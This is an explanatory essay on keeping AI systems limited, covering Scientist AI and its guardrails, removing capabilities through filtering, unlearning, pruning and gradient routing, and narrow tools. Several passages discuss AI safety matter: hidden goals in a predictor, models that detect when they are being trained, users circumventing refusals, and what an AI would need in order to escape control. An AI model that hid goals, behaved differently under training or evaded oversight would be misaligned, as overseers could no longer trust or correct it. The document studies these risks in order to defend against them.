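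Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* proposes a way to have general ability without a general agent. He pictures a large collection of AI services, each of which does a bounded task with bounded resources and then stops. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might develop new services as people need them. Together they could do almost anything, though no single service would need broad ability or a lasting goal. Gwern notes that Drexler expects such systems to outcompete agents economically, but Gwern himself predicts the opposite.

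Suppose a city wants to reduce traffic jams. One service forecasts the traffic, another proposes new timings for the traffic lights, and a third estimates the effect of each proposal. Officials then choose a proposal. Every service is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and so is the whole arrangement.

Now suppose the city stops requiring officials' approval and automatically carries out the highest-scoring proposal every five minutes. The services are the same as before, but together they now observe the roads, plan, act and observe again, so the whole system is an agent whose goal is to reduce traffic jams. Each service still forgets its task as soon as it finishes, but the traffic records carry information from one round to the next, just as notes give a language model with frozen weights a memory.

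Google Maps itself may have gone some way in this direction. Gwern points out that many drivers follow its routes, which changes the traffic, and that their phones report the new traffic to Google. Google presumably also runs constant experiments to see which changes make people use the product more. The designers meant it to be a tool, but the program, the company and the drivers together behave somewhat like an agent that tries to increase visits to Google's website.

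The people who make decisions between the steps, rather than the division of ability among services, therefore prevent an agent from forming. Amdahl's law explains why companies will want to remove these people. Drexler's design does make their removal easier to notice, because engineers can list which service sends its results to which. A regulator could also require a person at every point where the system affects the outside world. The corresponding points inside one large network would be much harder to find.

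Another difficulty is that companies often build their services from the same general model, as Microsoft did with its panel of AI doctors. Each service then has a narrow task, but its abilities are not limited to that task.

### An AI that estimates probabilities

Bengio's own proposal, Scientist AI, would remove a system's goals as well as its ability to carry out plans. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three parts. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system, so a person with locked-in syndrome, who can't move at all, may be highly intelligent and have none. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. They argue that loss of control requires all three, and that removing any one would prevent most forms of it. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, and the only action open to it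 would be estimating how likely statements are to be true.

Karnofsky's tool looks for the action that scores highest. Scientist AI would look for the best explanations of its data and use them to predict, among other things, what would happen if somebody took a particular action. It could predict what a thief would do next without sharing the thief's goal, as a detective can.

Bengio and colleagues think an ordinary language model can't easily be made to work like this, because it learns to continue human writing, and people write with goals and sometimes lie. If its training text contains the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the model learns that people write such things. Scientist AI would instead try to explain why someone wrote the sentence. They might have written it because it is true, because they were mistaken, or because they wanted to reassure investors. The system would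 then separately estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

The design has two parts. One generates possible explanations, or theories, and the other assigns probabilities. The weight of a theory $T$, given the data $D$, depends on how short it is and how well it predicts the data:

$$P(T \mid D) \;\propto\; 2^{-\ell(T)}\, P(D \mid T),$$

where $\ell(T)$ is the number of bits needed to write the theory down. To answer a question, the system averages the predictions of the theories according to their weights. The probability of an answer $Y$ to a question $X$ is

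$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(Y \mid X, T).$$

Suppose that researchers ask whether a new drug will damage the liver. One theory is that the body breaks the drug down quickly, which would make damage only 2% likely. Another is that the drug builds up in the liver, which would make it 80% likely. Both fit the data equally well, but the second takes two more bits to state, so it gets a quarter of the weight of the first. The weights are therefore 0.8 and 0.2, and the answer is

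$$0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.80 = 0.176,$$

or about 18%. A system that simply trusted the leading theory would have said 2%. Bengio and colleagues consider this caution a major safety advantage, because a single overconfident prediction can be enough to cause a disaster.

Nobody could list every theory, so neural networks would have to approximate this sum. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the system that would do this with a Predictor, which assigns probabilities, and an Explainer, which suggests explanations. For an easy question, the Predictor gives an estimate directly. For a harder one, the Explainer suggests relevant statements, such as "the drug builds up in the liver", and the Predictor estimates how likely each is and what would follow from it. The system averages over several such explanations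 and can show them to the user with the answer. Separate, ordinary code then releases or withholds the answer.

The Predictor would keep no memory between questions, so the same question would always get the same answer. It would therefore lack the stored notes that let a language model pursue a long project.

Bengio and colleagues also respond to Gwern's point about choosing what to learn. In the 2025 paper, they propose that the system suggest experiments based on how much each is likely to reduce its uncertainty about the competing theories. In the search for a lethal concentration, it would suggest testing 512 first, because either result would rule out half of the possibilities. The system would get most of the benefit of choosing its own data, but people would still control the laboratory and decide whether to run each experiment.

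### Vetting an agent's actions

Companies that already sell agents are unlikely to replace them with a system that only estimates probabilities. Bengio and colleagues therefore also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks each action an agent proposes before it takes effect. The guardrail estimates how likely the action is to break the safety rules under different plausible interpretations of them, and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

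Suppose that an agent looks after a hospital's computers and proposes to delete old records to free up space. The rule is that it must not harm patients. If "patients" means people now in treatment, the risk is 0.1%. If it includes people who might come back, the risk is 5%. The guardrail considers the first interpretation 90% likely and the second 10% likely, so the average risk is

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 0.59\%.$$

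With a limit of 1%, the average would be low enough for the agent to go ahead. But Bengio and colleagues also want the guardrail to be able to reject an action that is dangerous under only some interpretations, if those are plausible enough. Under this stricter standard, the guardrail would block the deletion, and a person could then decide what the rule means.

The 2026 version compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing. If $p_1$ is the probability of harm when the action goes ahead and $p_0$ the probability when it doesn't, the guardrail blocks the action if

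$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold that people set. If an action raises the risk from 0.1% to 1%, it multiplies the odds of harm by about ten. The comparison prevents the guardrail from blaming an action for harm that was likely anyway. But an action that raised the risk from one in a billion to one in a hundred million would also multiply the odds by ten, so a sensible threshold probably has to depend on the kind of harm.

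A reliable guardrail could solve much of the problem of slow approval. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person needs a minute to check each one, checking them all would take about 167 hours. If people checked only the actions that a guardrail flagged, and it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, they would have about 100 to check, which would take less than two hours. They could then keep up with the agent, but any harmful action that the guardrail missed would go ahead at once.

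Bengio and colleagues say that the guardrail must also be at least as capable cognitively as the agent it guards, because a cleverer agent could find actions whose harm the guardrail doesn't foresee. A company with a superhuman agent would therefore need a superhuman guardrail. Scientist AI is an unusual kind of limited AI, because its designers want to restrict its autonomy while making it as broad and competent as they can. Like the general models that companies sell now, it wouldn't be passively safe in the way a wing optimiser is.

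### Hidden goals, self-fulfilling answers and honest mistakes

A system with no intended goals might still develop some. If training rewarded a forecaster for being right in the long run, it could do well by making the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues try to rule this out with a requirement they call consequence-invariance. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset. It can predict the effects of its own answers, but training never rewards or selects it based on those effects.

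A dangerous Predictor might still arise by chance, and in the 2026 paper Bengio and colleagues give a formula that limits the probability:

$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \;\le\; C \times R.$$

Suppose engineers set up many Predictors at random and, before any training, group them by how well they fit the data. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny, because to do serious harm a Predictor would have to underestimate danger on many separate occasions in a coordinated way. They expect $C$ to be modest, because training does not directly favour dangerous Predictors.

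If a disaster required forty independent underestimates, and each had a probability of one half, the share would be

$$2^{-40} \approx \frac{1}{1.1 \text{ trillion}}.$$

Even if training multiplied this by a thousand, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be about one in a billion. But mistakes in a neural network are often connected. If one misconception, such as too much trust in a certain kind of source, lowered all forty estimates, all forty errors would be as likely as one. The formula holds whatever causes the errors, but it is reassuring only if $C$ and $R$ are small in a real system, which researchers would have to measure. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary by the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, accepts that the case rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

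Even a perfectly honest forecaster could influence events. Suppose an AI is asked how likely a bank is to fail. If it answers 5%, customers will leave their money in the bank, and 5% will be correct. If it answers 90%, they will rush to withdraw their money, and 90% will be correct. Accuracy alone therefore can't determine which answer the AI should give. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, which in this case gives 5%. The 2026 design would leave the choice to separate code with rules that people can inspect.

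Questions with impossible assumptions cause a related problem. A conditional probability is a ratio,

$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X \text{ and } Y)}{P(X)},$$

and if $X$ is impossible, this is zero divided by zero. Any answer would then be consistent with the training, so a hidden goal could affect it without making the system any less accurate. Bengio and colleagues would have the guardrail reject questions whose assumptions are impossible or extremely unlikely.

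A neural network may also contain information that never appears in its explanations, even though the Explainer has to put its reasons into words and the Predictor checks whether they support the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved this problem, but they argue that a hidden planner would have to distort many answers in a coordinated way to do serious harm.

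An honest Predictor could also be wrong. If its data contain nothing about a hazard, even the best estimate of the danger from those data may be far too low. The formula doesn't cover this, because it defines danger by what the data support and not by the truth. It also doesn't cover misuse. A user could ask what somebody should do to build a weapon, carry out the first step, report the result and ask again. If a simple program did the asking, the user would have an agent. Whether Scientist AI stays limited therefore depends on the people who control access to it.

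### What LawZero has built

The theory is much more developed than the system. The plan depends on converting enormous amounts of text into statements that separate what people claimed from what researchers measured or proved. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues list what this conversion has to achieve but don't provide a finished method. The 2025 paper notes that researchers had used its techniques for generating theories only in particular domains and with networks much smaller than the leading models. Scale matters because most text records what people said, so the system would have to learn from a small share of verified facts how to judge claims about everything else.

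LawZero began work in June 2025 with \$40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Patriquin reports that in July 2026 it had about 40 staff and that its immediate aim was a guardrail companies could attach to existing models. Its managers hadn't decided what it would eventually sell. The 2025 paper had already described such a guardrail as a short-term plan, in which developers adapt an ordinary language model to estimate risks. The guardrail would be less trustworthy than the full design, because the underlying model would still have learned by imitating people.

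The organisation now has much more money and computing power. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company Nvidia. In September, the Canadian and German governments gave it 300 million Canadian dollars for more researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

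LawZero's published experiments so far concern other organisations' language models. In one, its researchers disturbed the internal activity of models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families while they read a passage, then asked them which sentence the disturbance had affected. The models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Because developers use one of these disturbances during training, the researchers discuss whether a model might detect that it is being trained. That would be a problem for anyone who relies on tests of a general model's behaviour. The experiment did not test Scientist AI, which LawZero was still building in November 2026.

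LawZero says it is also researching agents built on top of the Predictor, in the same summary where it sets out its safety case. The safety case doesn't cover those agents. So even the organisation most committed to AI without goals expects people to want systems that act.

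## Removing capabilities from general models

Even if people want general models that act, developers could try to remove the abilities that would do the most harm. A model that explains school biology, writes software and books flights doesn't need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Companies usually train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model still has the knowledge, and users keep finding ways around the refusals. Researchers have tried four ways to produce models without the knowledge: leaving it out of the training data, erasing it from the trained network, extracting a smaller specialist from a large model, and confining the unwanted ability to one part of the network and then deleting that part. These methods have worked best on facts, and there is much less evidence that they work on general skills such as planning.

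### Leaving documents out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They trained one model on all the data and others on data filtered to remove documents on biology that might help somebody make a weapon. A simple program first flagged documents that contained enough suspicious terms to need a closer look. The strictest version of the filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version, for the final stage, used a small neural network to check the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

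O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Someone who always picks the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, although random guessing would give 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores in everyday reasoning, reading and subjects other than biology did not noticeably fall.

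Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. The researchers point out that this isn't much in absolute terms, since someone equipped to run a hundred steps can easily run thousands. They think good teaching material may be harder to get than computing power. Adding deliberately false biology to the training data gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught the models how to guess.

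### Leaving single words out

Filtering whole documents wastes a lot of harmless text. An article about growing vegetables indoors may contain one sentence on food poisoning, and a filter has to keep or discard all of it. Short passages can matter, too. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. In ordinary training, the loss adds up how badly the model predicts each token $x_t$ from the ones before it. They left the unwanted tokens out of the sum:

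$$L(w) = -\sum_t (1-m_t)\,\log p_w(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if a classifier marks the token as unwanted and 0 otherwise. The model still reads the marked words, but it never learns to predict them. In a stricter version, the researchers also replaced those words with a blank.

The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too few for dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. With the stricter version of token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With filtering of whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one, when asked about common complaints, wrote that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria".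 They became slightly worse at biology but not measurably worse at more distant subjects.

Rathi and Radford found that after the same refusal training, models from the stricter version of the filtering declined medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. A model that knows nothing about a subject might be expected to miss questions it ought to refuse, but the researchers suggest that the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach them to answer questions on one and refuse the other.

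Filtering worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger. But Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few passages that a filter misses. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) are more worried, citing research on deliberately corrupted training data in which the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If a filter misses 1% of the hazardous documents, it lets through 10 out of 1,000 but 10,000 out of a million, so larger training sets would need more accurate filters.

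Accuracy is already a problem for filters that remove hazardous training data. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Several leading companies say they filter their training data for hazards, but when O'Brien and colleagues looked in 2025, none had explained precisely what it removed or how well the removal worked.

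### Erasing knowledge from a finished model

Filtering requires a developer to train a new model, which for the largest ones is enormously expensive. Unlearning starts with a finished model and changes its weights. The developer supplies one collection of texts to forget and another whose contents the model should keep. A widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), works on the network's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In simplified form, it looks for weights $w$ that minimise

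$$\|h_w(x_{\text{forget}}) - r\|^2 + \alpha\,\|h_w(x_{\text{keep}}) - h_{\text{old}}(x_{\text{keep}})\|^2 .$$

Here $h_w(x)$ is the activity that text $x$ produces in the network, $h_{\text{old}}(x)$ is the activity it produced before unlearning, and $r$ is a random target. The first term replaces the network's response to the unwanted subject with noise. The second term preserves its other responses, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that term.

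Unlearned models do well on ordinary tests. O'Brien and colleagues tried circuit breaking, a related method that also scrambles the activity that hazardous text produces. It suppressed biological knowledge about as well as filtering did, doing slightly better on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the model could not compare the choices.

The difference appeared when the researchers trained the models further. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even when the new training had nothing to do with biology, whereas the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology stayed the same. A company that adapts an unlearned model to its own business could therefore restore the hazardous capability by accident. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring knowledge removed by RMU took about a thirteenth as much retraining as restoring knowledge removed by strict token filtering.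 The gap grew with model size.

Unlearning probably hides knowledge more than it removes it. According to earlier research quoted in *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities. If so, most of the weights that encode the knowledge survive unlearning, and a small change is enough to make them useful again. A low test score after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

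### Cutting out a specialist

With pruning and distillation, the developer chooses which capabilities to keep rather than which to remove. The parity experiments suggested that some narrow skills are much easier to learn as part of broad training, so it would be useful to train a broad model first and then extract the skill.

To prune a network, Michaud and colleagues measured how much each part, such as a single artificial neuron, mattered for the narrow task. The score for a part $g$ was

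$$s_g = \big|\,\mathbb{E}\,[L(w) - L(w_{-g})]\,\big|,$$

the average change in the loss on that task when they switched $g$ off. They deleted the parts with the lowest scores and then trained what was left on the narrow task to repair the damage. In distillation, they instead trained a small new network to imitate the large one's outputs, including the probabilities it gives to answers it does not choose.

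Michaud and colleagues first used handwritten digits to compare pruning a general network with training a new, specialised one. The large general network recognised all ten digits, and the specialists had to recognise the even ones with 97% accuracy. Pruning produced smaller specialists from less data than either distillation or training from scratch. For language models, the narrow task was to predict text in files of Python code, and the general model was Llama-3.2-1B, an open-weight model with about a billion weights. Pruning it again took much less data to reach a given accuracy at a given size than training a new model, with or without distillation.

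These results show that pruning makes models smaller, but they do not establish that it removes abilities unrelated to the target task. Michaud and colleagues did not test the digit and Python models outside their narrow tasks, which they acknowledge as a limitation. A pruned Python model might still be able to answer many questions about Roman history, or it might have lost that ability.

There is some reason to suspect that a model's skills share neurons. After moderate retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting those that mattered least for Python. If the model had kept Python in one group of neurons and history in another, random deletion should have done much worse. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping its skills separate, and a network may also have to represent more features of the world than it has neurons. It can do this by spreading each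 feature over many neurons, so that each neuron helps with many unrelated things. Deleting a neuron therefore slightly damages several skills without completely removing any.

Michaud and colleagues examined this directly in small networks that had learned two separate groups of parity tasks. They deleted as many neurons as they could while still being able to restore performance on one group's hardest task. Often they could also partly restore performance on the other group's task, which they had tried to remove. How entangled the two were depended on the networks' random initial weights.

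They had more success when they trained the network further before pruning it, on the task they wanted to keep and with an added penalty:

$$L(w) + \lambda \sum_g \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i \in g} w_i^2}.$$

The penalty adds up the overall size of each neuron's weights, so a neuron that contributes little to the task shrinks until it can be deleted without loss. After training with this penalty, the researchers could not recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning. This is a clean removal of a skill, since a network has to compute parity and can't look it up, but both the skill and the network were tiny. On Python, the penalty made pruning less damaging at first, but pruning and retraining alone was more efficient overall.

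### Giving knowledge its own part of the network

If skills spread because nothing keeps them apart, engineers could keep them apart from the beginning of training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to do this. The developer reserves part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text on that subject may change only the reserved weights, which the developer deletes at the end. In the simplest form, each weight $w_i$ follows the usual training rule with one extra factor:

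$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\, m_i(x)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}.$$

The factor $m_i(x)$ is 0 if the text $x$ must not change that weight, and 1 if it may.

In their largest language model, with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues did this for just 20 common words from virology. Deleting the reserved part at first harmed the model's predictions of ordinary text even more than those of virology text, but a little retraining on ordinary text repaired most of the general damage. The loss on virology text stayed 0.18 above its original level, even after brief retraining on that subject, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. Almost all of the difference remained when the researchers ignored the 20 words, so the deletion had affected the wider subject.

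Shilov and colleagues developed a successor called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. They switched the reserved part off while training on some of the articles about other subjects, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. The finished model knew less biology than filtered models with the same general knowledge. Restoring its biology knowledge took about seven times as much retraining as for a model treated with RMU, and as much as for a strictly filtered one. The method needed about 5% more computing than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

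The main advantage over filtering is that the method tolerates mistakes in the labels. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so the share of the unlabelled text that had any lasting effect was

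$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%.$$

Once the reserved part of the model has started to handle Spanish, most of what the model learns from unlabelled Spanish text seems to end up there too. A filter would have let all of that text through. Leakage into the rest of the model shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. But even the Wikipedia model is tiny by commercial standards, and the researchers measured only how well it predicted text, not what it could do.

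### Facts, skills and tendencies

The strongest of these results concern knowledge, such as facts about pathogens or diseases. Planning, persuasion and programming are skills, and the text that teaches them is much harder to identify. O'Brien and colleagues argue that filtering works for precise facts because a model can learn them only from a small share of its documents. Persuasion appears in speeches, advertisements, novels, court judgments and fundraising letters, so a filter that removed all of it would leave very little to train on.

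Programming is an intermediate case. Code is easy to recognise, so a filter could probably remove most of it, but the model would then lose one of the main abilities customers pay for. Removing only the dangerous uses of programming is harder, as Claude Opus 5's skill at finding security flaws suggests. Cloud and colleagues describe such abilities as entangled and accept that removing one may necessarily harm the other, but they hope gradient routing will reduce this harm.

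Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their filter identifies text related to a subject, which may not be the text that gives a model its abilities. Some passages could improve a dangerous ability without mentioning anything dangerous. Removing Spanish comes closer to removing a skill, but Spanish is unusually easy to separate because its words rarely occur in English stories.

Removing a tendency, such as a readiness to insult people or to go along with harmful requests, is a different problem from removing knowledge. Filtering toxic text out of training data has sometimes made models less robust after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because a tendency, unlike a fact, doesn't depend on precise information. Cloud and colleagues did separate two behaviours in a simple simulated world, a grid of 25 squares. They wanted an agent that had learned to walk to a diamond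 or a ghost to seek only diamonds, but they could check which it had reached in only some rounds, and the agent could tell which rounds those were. Ordinary training taught it to avoid ghosts in those rounds and often to seek them in the others. With gradient routing, each behaviour developed in its own part of the network, and the agent pursued diamonds when the researchers used only the diamond part. This removed one destination but left the agent able to find its way around the grid, which is the closest thing to planning in the experiment.

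A filtered model can still use missing facts if somebody gives it a document containing them, because filtering leaves it able to read a passage and apply it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and their filtered models did well when given the relevant summary. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, and a model with both safeguards resisted more kinds of attack than a model with only one. None of the safeguards withstood every combination of attacks the researchers tried. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness with documents but did not test it.

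An agent with access to the web can look up facts that its developers removed. This matters less for misuse by an individual than it seems to, because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can find the right document can usually read it without the model. It matters more for loss of control, because the agent would still be able to plan. Even then, Rathi and Radford see an advantage in removing knowledge, since a model that has to work out a dangerous subject step by step gives monitoring systems more to detect. But such a model is still not passively safe.

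### Telling whether an ability is gone

Several researchers have proposed using resistance to retraining as a test of whether a model really lacks an ability. Let $T$ be the amount of training that a model needs to reach some level of the unwanted ability, and $T_0$ the amount that a similar model needs if it never had the ability. Developers could then look at the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{T}{T_0}.$$

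A $\rho$ close to 0 means the ability was only hidden, and a $\rho$ close to 1 means it is about as absent as in a model that never learned it. With the strictly filtered Wikipedia model as the comparison, $\rho$ was about 1 for selective gradient masking and about 1/7 for RMU.

A ratio of 1 is not enough for safety, because $T_0$ may be small. A general model that has never studied virology can learn it fairly quickly, since it already has strong reading skills and chemistry knowledge. A chess engine can't learn virology from any amount of text, because it can't take text as input. So a limit is trustworthy only if the missing ability is also hard for the model to acquire, even when somebody supplies documents and tools.

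The developer also has to decide which abilities to test. Filtering and unlearning target a list of dangers and leave everything else in the model, including dangers nobody listed. To make a general model narrow, engineers would have to prune it, or train it in some new way, until only the abilities needed for its task remained. For a programming model, they would then have to show that it had become poor at persuasion, biology and planning outside software, and stayed so after determined attempts to restore those abilities. Michaud and colleagues' pruned Python model would be a natural first model to test this way.

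## What a narrow limit prevents and what it leaves

Suppose engineers manage to build a narrow system that stays narrow, such as one that forecasts the weather, compares photographs of faces or looks for new medicines. They can measure how often it goes wrong, and they have good reason to think it could not escape their control. But a person could still use it to hurt others, and it could still make expensive mistakes very quickly. The limit also has no effect on the general systems that other people build.

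### Errors that people can count

Relins and Birks explain the first benefit using the example of police work. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a preprint that has not yet gone through peer review, they compare the narrow tools that police forces have used for years with general language models. A face-matching program has a single job, which is to judge whether two photographs show the same person. Its developers settle what counts as a right answer before they train it, and they collect pairs of photographs with known answers. If the program is wrong in a fraction $p$ of cases and testers try $n$ independent pairs, their estimate of $p$ has a 95% margin of error of about

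$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 10,000 pairs and an error rate of 1%, the margin of error is 0.2 percentage points. Testers can also calculate the error rate separately for each ethnic group. If only 500 of the pairs show people from one group, the margin for that group is about 0.9 points, so testers know they need more photographs of people from that group. They can also change one part of an image at a time to see what influences the result. Because similar programs in other cities do the same job, each force can learn from the others' results.

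A general model that summarises witness statements can't be checked against a comparable list of right answers. A summary can mislead by omitting an alibi even if every sentence in it is true. Even computer code, which is unusually easy to check, can have faults that tests miss. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study in which programs written by general models passed their automatic tests but were often still unfit for use.

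Human oversight also works better with the narrow tool. An officer who learns that two faces probably match can add information the program doesn't have, for instance that the suspect was in prison that day. To check a summary of a long file, the officer has to read the file, which is the work the model was supposed to save. But if officers reread a random sample of one file in twenty, they would keep most of the time savings and learn roughly how often the summaries omit something important. Relins and Birks therefore go too far when they conclude that it is incoherent to expect both the time savings and meaningful oversight. Still, the sample's result would apply only to one task and one version of the model, and a general model has many tasks.

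An error rate can be known and still be too high. If a program wrongly matches one innocent face in a thousand and police scan a crowd of 50,000, it will flag about 50 innocent people, even if only five people in the crowd are wanted. Relins and Birks acknowledge that narrow tools have a poor record in criminal justice. Testing gives the police the chance to discover such problems beforehand and decide not to use the program.

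Some of the advantage also comes from narrow tools being hard to build. They need labelled data and specialist engineers, so organisations adopt few of them, and regulators can keep up. That may not last, since AI that writes software could make narrow tools much cheaper. Each tool would be as easy to test as before, but there would be more of them.

### Too little knowledge to escape

The second benefit is a lower risk of losing control of the system. In their 2025 paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues argue that even superhuman narrow systems, such as chess programs, are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control. To escape, a system would probably have to understand its own situation, get through computer security, find somewhere else to run and avoid attention. To rule out escape, a developer only has to show that every workable plan requires at least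 one ability the system lacks.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using a general AI that only answers questions to write training examples about one subject, then training a separate, narrow system on those examples. If the subject involved no persuasion or hacking, people could have "strong assurances" that the narrow system couldn't escape by itself, even if it were superhuman at its job. As with AlphaProof, the model that wrote the examples would still have broad abilities.

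They make two exceptions for narrow systems that act as agents and try to preserve themselves. Such an agent might create a more capable version of itself, which seems most likely if its field is AI research. It might also cooperate with agents that have the skills it lacks. They therefore consider a system with no agency the safest kind. They would still accept a narrow agent if its abilities made the remaining risk small enough, and they would restrict its actions to its own field, such as steering a car or operating laboratory equipment.

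### A drug-design program that looked for poisons

Limiting an AI to a narrow job does not make it safe if the job itself is dangerous. In 2021 a Swiss conference on arms control invited a company that uses AI to search for medicines, which led the company's researchers to ask what harm their own software could do. The software normally marks down molecules that it predicts to be toxic, but the researchers made it favour them. According to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, it proposed tens of thousands of candidates in less than six hours, including known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic. Fabio Urbina and his co-authors published the result in 2022 as a warning and withheld the operational details. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presents it as a "wake-up call"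 for companies that use AI to discover drugs.

The program had no plans of its own and could only propose molecules. It was about as unlikely as a wing optimiser to escape human control. But a program that helps chemists avoid poisons must be able to identify them, and somebody else can use the same ability to look for them. Making the program narrower would not have removed the problem, because a drug-design program that couldn't predict toxicity would be a bad one.

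It is less clear how much such a program would help a real attacker. Nobody made or tested the molecules, so the toxicity figures are only predictions. In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) agree that the result should alert people, but argue that existing chemical weapons would be easier to use than new ones, because an attacker would first have to develop a way to produce the new ones. International law already bans new chemical weapons too. They also note that experts once worried that 3D printing would help people get around controls on weapons equipment, but the technology has not developed in the way those experts feared. One of them, Cédric Invernizzi, also co-wrote Urbina's paper, so he was not trying to dismiss its result.

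Biological design tools raise the same problem. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier assessment of 57 leading tools by RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They rated 13 tools red (high concern) and another 15 amber (needing a closer look). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which appears to cover the same set, reports that 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. That would be 8 of the 13, and developers can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

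Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes progress as steady but not sudden. The newer models of proteins and genes still have trouble predicting how mutations affect viruses and handling cases unlike their training data. Laboratory work also remains a major constraint, because automated laboratories can repeat particular procedures but can't do the range of work a human researcher does. Teran expects this to change within two to five years if systems begin to design molecules, test them and learn from the results in a continuous cycle.

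Developers can filter the training data of these tools, as they can for language models. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, excluded viruses known to infect humans. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* considers a similar approach for chemistry and divides attackers by their resources. It warns that governments may be able to reconstruct missing data or build their own models, so withholding data mainly defends against individuals and small groups.

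Another safeguard, outside the software, is to screen orders for DNA. Someone who wants to turn a biological design into a real organism usually needs DNA, which specialist companies make to order. In February 2026 two American senators introduced a bill that would require these companies to screen orders and check who their customers are. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that existing screening rules don't bind the whole private market. Teran adds that screening by similarity to known threats could miss new designs, and reports proposals to screen instead for what a sequence does. These measures apply whether a design came from a narrow tool, a general model or a human biologist, which is a considerable advantage over restricting one kind of AI.

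### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A narrow system can also do great damage by accident. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, switched on new software for sending orders to the stock market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that a technician had copied the new code to only seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still contained an old, unused function, and a setting meant to activate the new code activated that function instead. The function no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept buying and selling. Over about 45 minutes the firm made some 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost more than \$460 million. At one point staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

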